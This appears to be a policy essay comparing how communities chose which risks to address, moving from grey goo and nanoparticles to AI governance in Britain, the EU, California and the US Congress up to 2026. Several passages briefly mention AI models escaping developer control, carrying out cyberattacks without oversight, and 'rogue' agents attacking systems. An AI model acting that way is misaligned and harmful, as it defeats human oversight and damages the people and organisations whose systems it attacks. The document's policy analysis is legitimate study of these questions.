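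Cobb lists rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable among the meeting's immediate reforms, and thinks people should argue about a technology before anyone is making money from it. That helps explain why scientists could take up the issue of mirror life so readily. Few careers or companies depend on a mirror bacterium, whereas scientists who do gain-of-function research already have laboratories and grants to defend. Deciding where to stop the research will be harder, because mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs but could also be used to build a mirror cell.

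### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom. Making products in useful quantities would take a great many machines, so they would also need to copy themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, an outcome people called *grey goo*.

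The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the machines never run out of energy or suitable material. *E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes, nearly as fast as Drexler's machines, but it runs out of food long before it could consume the planet. Drexler worried that artificial machines might be able to use materials that living things cannot.

For more than a decade his ideas circulated mostly among enthusiasts. In 2000 the US government started a large nanotechnology research programme. That April, Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that some technologies were too dangerous to develop. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a deadly swarm of tiny machines, came out in November 2002. In April 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

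The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines were impossible. He said a machine that placed single atoms would need fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction took place and too sticky to let go of the atom they were carrying. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that molecular machinery must be possible in principle because living cells build complicated molecules all the time. In their final exchange, in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley objected that cell machinery works in water and cannot make materials such as steel, and accused Drexler of having "scared our children".

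Neither Drexler nor Smalley did an experiment that could settle whether self-replicating nanomachines could be built. Smalley had shown only that one way of building them would fail, and the existence of living cells does not prove that anyone could build a machine that eats rock. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing might achieve. By then, most nanotechnologists had treated the question as closed for more than two years.

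### How nanoparticles became the accepted risk

In a chapter of *Governing Future Technologies* (Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, 2010), science policy researchers Arie Rip and Marloes van Amerom explain how this happened by comparing the situation to a landscape. Nobody designs the landscape as a whole, but every action changes its slopes a little, making some moves easier and others harder. Priorities that later look agreed may therefore be ones that no one ever decided on.

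Drexler's vision had helped to attract interest in nanotechnology, but once governments were paying for research, scientists no longer needed it, and his warnings could now put that funding at risk. The German physicist Wolfgang Heckl feared that research could lose its funding if enough readers of *Prey* telephoned their senators. In 2003 an early version of an American research bill called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term. After protests from scientists, and possibly lobbying by business, the final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", an ordinary process that chemists already used.

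The other change was in how people talked about *nanoparticles*, which are particles less than about 100 billionths of a metre across. Manufacturers were starting to put them in products such as sunscreen and tyres. In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a halt to making new nanoparticles until their effects were better understood. Nanotechnology's promoters denied there was a problem. When Greenpeace published a fairly balanced report in July 2003, a spokesman for the NanoBusiness Alliance called it "industrial terrorism".

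In May 2004 Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared the possible risks of carbon nanotubes, which are extremely thin, strong fibres, with those of asbestos. Asbestos claims had cost insurers huge sums. A rival, Munich Re, had raised concerns about nanotechnology in January 2002, but almost nobody had responded. Rip and van Amerom think Swiss Re's report would have had as little effect two years earlier. By 2004 toxicologists had results from animals, and campaigners and officials were already arguing about what to do.

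The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report that July. The British government had commissioned it in June 2003, soon after the controversy over Prince Charles. The two academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known. In an annex on grey goo, they said they had seen no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems.

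Almost everyone then had a reason to accept nanoparticles as the main risk. Toxicologists could test them, regulators could adapt existing chemical laws, and companies could keep selling products while the research continued. Campaigners no longer needed grey goo to attract attention. In July 2004 the ETC Group denied ever having talked about grey goo, although the group had listed it as a concern the year before, and Prince Charles said he had never believed in it. Drexler had just co-written an article arguing that molecular factories would not need self-copying machines and that military misuse was a more pressing danger. Journalists reported this as an admission that he had been wrong.

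### Whether the alarm helped research on toxicity

Laurent and Petit (2005), in *Nanosciences and its Convergence with other Technologies*, observed that some writers used grey goo to catch readers' attention before discussing the toxicity of nanomaterials. The ETC Group's report of January 2003 discussed both. If fear of grey goo drew attention to toxicity, a far-fetched catastrophe helped people take an everyday harm seriously rather than distracting them from it.

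The British inquiry is the best evidence for this. Without Prince Charles, the government might well have waited longer to commission it. But toxicity research did not depend on the alarm. Scientists at Rice University in Texas told the US Environmental Protection Agency in March 2002 that manufactured nanomaterials might build up in the body. That was eight months before *Prey* and more than a year before the headlines about the prince.

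The alarm may also have caused some delay, because it let promoters treat anyone who mentioned risk as a crank, as the reaction to Greenpeace's report suggests. The delay was probably short, since the US congressman Sherwood Boehlert dismissed critics as "on the extreme" in 2003 but was asking for more money for risk research by 2005. On balance, the alarm about grey goo probably helped a little in Britain and made little difference elsewhere. Even after 2004, risk research received a small share of nanotechnology spending.

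The public may never have been very frightened of grey goo. The ETC Group searched the internet in 2004 and found that most pages mentioning it as a threat came from scientists and promoters worried about public misunderstanding.

Other subjects besides grey goo also faded. In the early 2000s people had asked whether nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries or start an arms race. These questions, and the question of whether a given product was worth making at all, got much less attention once "risk" came to mean health and environmental damage. The Dutch government held a public dialogue on nanotechnology from 2009 that was open to such questions, but Krabbenborg, in *A democratic inquiry launched and lost*, found that the issues people raised were never connected to decisions in research and policy institutions.

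### What is now known about nanoparticles

How dangerous a nanoparticle is depends largely on its shape, how long it lasts in the body and how much of it people take in. A particle is not dangerous just because it is small. Laurent and Petit note that a litre of city air typically contains 10 to 20 million nanoparticles, mostly from burning fuel.

The comparison with asbestos was partly right. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues in Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long ones caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. The cells that clear debris can't swallow a fibre much longer than themselves. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of long, stiff nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of tumours in rats and mice. It said the evidence on other types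 was too weak to classify them.

Studies of people are much less conclusive. Some have found signs of inflammation in workers who handle nanotubes, but none has established that nanotubes cause cancer or lung disease in people. This is only mildly reassuring, because asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear and few people worked with nanotubes before 2000.

The most visible regulatory decision was the European Union's 2022 ban on titanium dioxide in food, where it was used as a white colouring that consists partly of nanoparticles. The European Food Safety Authority had said in 2021 that it could no longer consider the colouring safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. Britain and the United States still allow it. The evidence so far supports caution about particular materials but does not suggest a disaster on the scale of asbestos.

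### Who drew the boundaries, and on what evidence

At Asilomar a handful of people decided which risks to address, and critics can still name them and ask for their reasons. The organisers excluded weapons because of how people might react and because a treaty existed. How likely or serious each danger was had little to do with their decisions. In nanotechnology the choice of risks emerged from the actions of chemists, investors, campaigners, insurers and officials, so nobody had to give a reason for it. That also made it harder to challenge, because Drexler had no committee to appeal to.

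The nanotechnologists chose which risks to address less deliberately than the genetic engineers did, but their choice fitted the evidence better. By 2004 researchers had studied nanotubes in animals, while nobody had built anything resembling a self-replicating machine. The scientists at Asilomar spent three and a half days on a danger for which they had almost no data, and left out weapons programmes that several governments were known to have run.

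Both communities chose to address the danger that scientists could study and manage with laboratory methods. The geneticists kept a possible epidemic and dropped weapons and social questions, while the nanotechnologists kept a workplace hazard and dropped a catastrophe, so they did not share a preference for catastrophic or everyday harms. Their choices fit the organisational explanation of how communities choose risks, but they need not have been protecting themselves, since it makes little sense to spend a conference on questions that nobody present can answer. The geneticists' example also complicates Stix and Maas's view that policymakers listen to united communities, because the geneticists united largely by leaving out the issues that would have divided them.

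Leaving a risk out is easier to justify if someone else is dealing with it. Biological weapons were covered by a treaty, though it had no inspectors, and for years the commercial use of genetic engineering was mostly left to patent lawyers and investors. The alteration of human embryos eventually got its own international meetings, but they did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from creating the first gene-edited babies, whose births he announced in November 2018, the day before one of the meetings opened.

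## What governments and funders of AI work have put first since 2023

In February 2025 the British government announced that its AI Safety Institute would not focus on bias. It said that somebody else was dealing with the problem, much as the Asilomar organisers had when they left out weapons. Decisions like this test the distraction hypothesis in a way Hoes and Gilardi's opinion experiments could not, because an agency that takes on one subject may have to drop another. But governments usually have several motives, so before blaming talk of catastrophe for the loss of other work, we need to consider national security, corporate lobbying and political hostility to work on discrimination.

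### The British institute's new remit

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when the possibility of AI causing human extinction was in the news. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), included "systemic discrimination" in the plans for early tests. Alarm about catastrophe helped create a public body that also planned to study bias.

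The institute did some of this work. In February 2024 it described a test in which a chatbot gave career advice to an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. The chatbot suggested becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when the teenager's parents were rich, and 13 per cent when they were not.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would gain a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's *Our Research Agenda* later listed six areas of risk. The table compares the 2023 plan with the remit after the change.

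| Subject | 2023 plan | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included, with closer ties to defence and security agencies |
| Loss of control | Included | Included |
| Manipulation of users | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Cybercrime only | Included, with a new team |
| Effects on jobs and over-reliance on AI | Not listed | Included |
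| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped |

In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on". Given the career-advice test, this is hard to accept in the case of bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

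The department had already launched that small programme in 2023, the same year as the institute, and it provided just over £465,000 in total, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). Kyle announced no more money for it. He also mentioned work on *assurance*, which means checking that AI systems do what their makers claim, but he did not say who would take over the institute's tests for bias.

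Critics noticed at once that the UK AI Safety Institute had dropped its focus on bias. The Independent quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the agency's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI.

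The government most often gave national security as its reason, and the new partnerships fit that. Relations with Washington may also have mattered. Three days before the renaming, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had complained of "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris and said AI must be free of ideological bias. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle's documents don't mention American pressure, so its influence is a guess based on timing.

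The distraction hypothesis explains only part of the change, because the government was choosing crime and security over discrimination rather than catastrophe over everyday harm. Tests for bias disappeared while work on weapons and loss of control continued, but the AI Security Institute also took on fraud and child sexual abuse images, which are everyday harms with identifiable victims. In April 2026 it published research on reducing *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

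American officials were more open about their dislike of work on bias. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had addressed both kinds of harm by requiring developers to give the government the results of safety tests and instructing agencies on discrimination. In June the government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from the government's main guide to AI risk. It also asked officials to test whether advanced models could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

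Partisan opposition is enough to explain why the US government retreated from addressing AI bias, because Republicans had campaigned against diversity programmes long before they took much interest in rogue AI. Testing for catastrophic risks survived partly because officials could describe it as national security work.

### How the EU chose four risks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. To help them comply, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter have to assess four "specified systemic risks":

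- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, explains how the drafters reached this list. They began with the five types of risk in the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then applied the Act's definition of a systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and must be able to spread widely and have a significant effect on the EU market.

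The drafters also took international approaches into account and considered whether a risk grows with a model's abilities or number of users, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage. The appendix doesn't weight or score these features.

This procedure favours catastrophes. Suppose that only the newest model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, while both the newest model and one from three years ago mark down job applicants with foreign names. The nerve agent risk is clearly specific to advanced capabilities, but the discrimination is not, even if the new model screens a hundred times as many applicants. Only one of the drafters' additional features, that a harm grows with the number of users, clearly favours including discrimination.

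The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among six systemic risks. The second separated the main risks from others that companies should consider. By the third, in March 2025, discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to the optional one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

Several groups that had taken part in the drafting objected. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the draft made assessing discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy optional. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that a company could decline to tell its business customers about any optional risk it had not selected. The letter also cited a report that EU legislators had expressed "great concern".

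*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gives the most detailed objection. The drafters had argued that other laws were better suited to dealing with fundamental rights. CDT replied that those laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules on hiring software mainly bind whoever builds or uses the finished product. A small recruitment company that builds its product on a biased general-purpose model may have no way to retrain that model and little information about its training data.

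CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination isn't specific to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models processed African-American English better than smaller ones but also showed more bias against its speakers. If that result is typical, some kinds of discrimination would meet the drafters' test.

The final code did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it partly addressed the critics' concerns. Companies must draw on a list of examples, including discrimination, privacy and the environment, when they look for other systemic risks. They can still drop a risk if they decide it doesn't meet the definition. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for a breach of fundamental-rights law.

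This is the clearest case so far of an everyday harm being dropped from a list of risks while catastrophic risks stayed on it. People who worry about catastrophe had some influence over the text, since Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. But the drafters did not drop discrimination to make room for other risks, since the list shrank from six risks to four and could have included discrimination alongside the catastrophic ones.

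A narrow reading of the Act probably mattered more. Lobbying may have too, because companies generally want fewer compulsory assessments. Some companies had asked the drafters to make outside testing optional, but the final code still requires it unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company can't find a qualified tester.

### Two Californian laws from one session

In autumn 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. He also signed SB 243, which addresses an everyday harm from *companion chatbots*, which hold human-like conversations to meet users' social needs.

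| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 13 October 2025 |
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Operators of companion chatbots |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No minimum |
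| Main duties | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Tell users they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise, have a procedure for users who mention suicide, protect known minors from sexual content |
| Enforcement | The state can seek up to $1 million per violation | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also requires a particular kind of cause, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Its threshold is very low compared with others in this debate. Grey and Segerie's threshold, 10 per cent of the world's population, is 16 million times higher. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses 50 deaths to judge large industrial accidents, but it specifies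 how often such an accident may happen. SB 53 refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk", so developers have to decide how small a probability they can ignore.

Suppose that 60 people killed themselves in one year after companion chatbots encouraged them to, each in a separate conversation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover those deaths, because no single incident killed more than 50 people. SB 243 would apply from the first case. SB 53 alone would have left these users without protection, but California's legislature passed both laws within days of each other.

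SB 53 was a milder replacement for SB 1047, a bill on advanced models that several large AI companies opposed and Newsom vetoed in 2024. Individual families played a much larger part in SB 243. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for it, and the parents of a Californian teenager sued OpenAI over his suicide while legislators were still considering the bill.

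Newsom also vetoed two bills about everyday harms that October. AB 1064 would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots much more tightly, and SB 7 would have limited employers' use of software to discipline or fire workers. He said both were too broad, and business groups had opposed them. He has therefore vetoed strict bills on both catastrophic and everyday harms, which is more consistent with industry lobbying than with catastrophic risks distracting from everyday ones. The state also still acted on discrimination at work, as its civil rights regulator brought in rules on biased hiring software on 1 October.

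### What other states have passed

Most American AI laws are about everyday harms. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. In roughly the first half of the year, Ballotpedia, which tracks state politics, counted more than 60 new laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Manatt Health, a consultancy, counted 33 laws on AI in health care by October. Utah, Maine, New York and California passed rules on chatbots. Only California and New York passed laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

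These totals can't be added together because the three organisations use different definitions, and a law on therapy chatbots could count under both health care and chatbots. Laws also vary greatly in importance. One deepfake law may only add a phrase to an existing crime, whereas New York's and California's laws on advanced models apply to companies whose products people use all over the world. But the difference between two laws and several dozen is too large for these problems to explain. Legislators passed many laws about fake sexual images, so talk of extinction did not take up all their time.

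The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fakes made with AI. The US Senate passed it without opposition in February 2025, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April.

Laws against discrimination by AI did worse. Colorado passed the first broad state law on biased AI in hiring, lending and housing in 2024, but in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after businesses objected to the cost. That December President Trump singled out Colorado's law in an executive order against state AI rules, saying it might force models to produce false results. The order also proposed overriding state AI laws, but exempted those that protect children.

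So some everyday harms got higher priority than others. Republicans and Democrats both wanted to protect children and victims of fake sexual images, but they disagreed about discrimination, and measures against it imposed costs on many employers. This difference would be unexpected if the only factor were catastrophic risks drawing attention away from everyday harms.

### Where the money goes

Britain has published enough figures for a rough comparison. DSIT (2025) gives the department's planned budget for the AI Security Institute, and the UK government announced the institute's £5 million fund for outside researchers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the increases of October 2026.

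| Programme | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year until 2029/30 | All its work, from weapons to fraud and effects on society |
| Increase for the institute, October 2026 | £120m | Testing new systems and developing technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A new laboratory, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
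| National Cyber Shield and a centre for finding software flaws | £130m | Protecting infrastructure, public services and businesses |
| Research on AI and jobs | £10m a year | How AI will change work and how to prepare |
| The institute's Challenge Fund | £5m | Research on AI security, at up to £200,000 a project |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Just over £465,000 | Ways to reduce bias and discrimination |

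The whole fairness programme was worth about as much as two of the Challenge Fund's largest grants. But the security rows include spending on everyday harms as well as catastrophes, since cyber defences and disease surveillance also help against ordinary attacks and outbreaks. The table also leaves out what the equality regulator and employment tribunals spend on discrimination, because nobody separates out the cases that involve AI.

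The October increases, worth £415 million for security and biosecurity, followed security incidents that summer during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the incidents had put pressure on governments to act. Work on jobs gained much less from the same package, at £10 million a year. The announcement gives no sign that ministers took any of the new money from work on bias, which already had very little funding.

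Charitable funders have had quite different priorities. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, spent about $46 million on it in 2023, according to an estimate by the writer Stephen McAleese. In November that year, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, emphasizing rights, democracy and workers. In October 2025, another group of ten foundations, called Humanity AI, promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security.

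Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, about twice what Open Philanthropy spent on catastrophic risk from AI in 2023. But the pledge may include grants that foundations would have made anyway, and some of the money will pay for teaching or the arts rather than for preventing harm. The Open Philanthropy figure covers one donor in one year. It excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety research and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute has received, most of it from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. These totals can't establish which side has more money, but they suggest that large foundations kept funding work on present harms after the warnings of 2023, much as Grunewald had found in one earlier grant.

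Research on bias has lost government money in the United States, for reasons unrelated to fears of rogue AI. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, published a report attacking about 3,500 National Science Foundation grants as left-wing ideology. In April 2025 the foundation began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation. Most of the cancelled grants had nothing to do with AI, but the cuts made it harder for American universities to pay for research on whom AI systems treat unfairly.

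### Congress after the warnings of September 2026

The public alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best recent test of what governments put first, because it was sudden and concerned extinction. Congress responded within days. A House Democrat said that legislators should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Cruz was by then negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. People familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely prompted the negotiations (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

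Senator Cruz had attacked research grants on diversity, and he was also willing to negotiate with Democrats over dangerous AI. His opposition to the diversity research did not depend on concern about dangerous AI drawing his attention away from it.

Agreement was harder to reach than the first reactions suggested. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that President Trump still opposed regulation. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found legislators more willing to regulate but without a quick way to do it. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies following the Senate Commerce Committee's talks. People who suspect regulatory capture will see OpenAI's support as a warning sign, though a company may also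 support a bill because it expects something worse if the talks fail.

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his plan to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

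Such a law would respond to fear of losing control, but it could also help with smaller harms. If an agent broke into a dentist's computers and copied patients' records, the dentist might be able to sue even though nobody's life was in danger. The law would not help a job applicant whom a program rejected because of her race, since there was no attack.

Hawley and Blumenthal had worked on both kinds of harm before the alarm. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models for government tests, including tests for loss of control. A month later they introduced another to keep companion chatbots away from children. Hawley and a Democrat also proposed that companies report jobs lost to AI. The senators seem to take up these issues because they distrust technology companies, and focusing more on one has not stopped them from taking up another.

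The other actions that autumn targeted catastrophe more directly. Neither Sanders and Casar's planned ban on superintelligent AI nor Public Citizen's lawsuit against the AI companies would change how an employer uses its existing hiring software. A few months is too short to tell whether legislators neglected other bills as a result, since many bills on discrimination had stalled before September.

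Protections against everyday harms could still be greatly weakened if Congress passes a safety bill that overrides state laws. In 2025, Cruz led an attempt to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Campaigners for children, artists and AI safety all opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. If supporters of a ban on state rules demanded one in exchange for a federal law on rogue AI, people who fear catastrophe might accept, and state laws on chatbots, health care and hiring could disappear along with those on advanced models.
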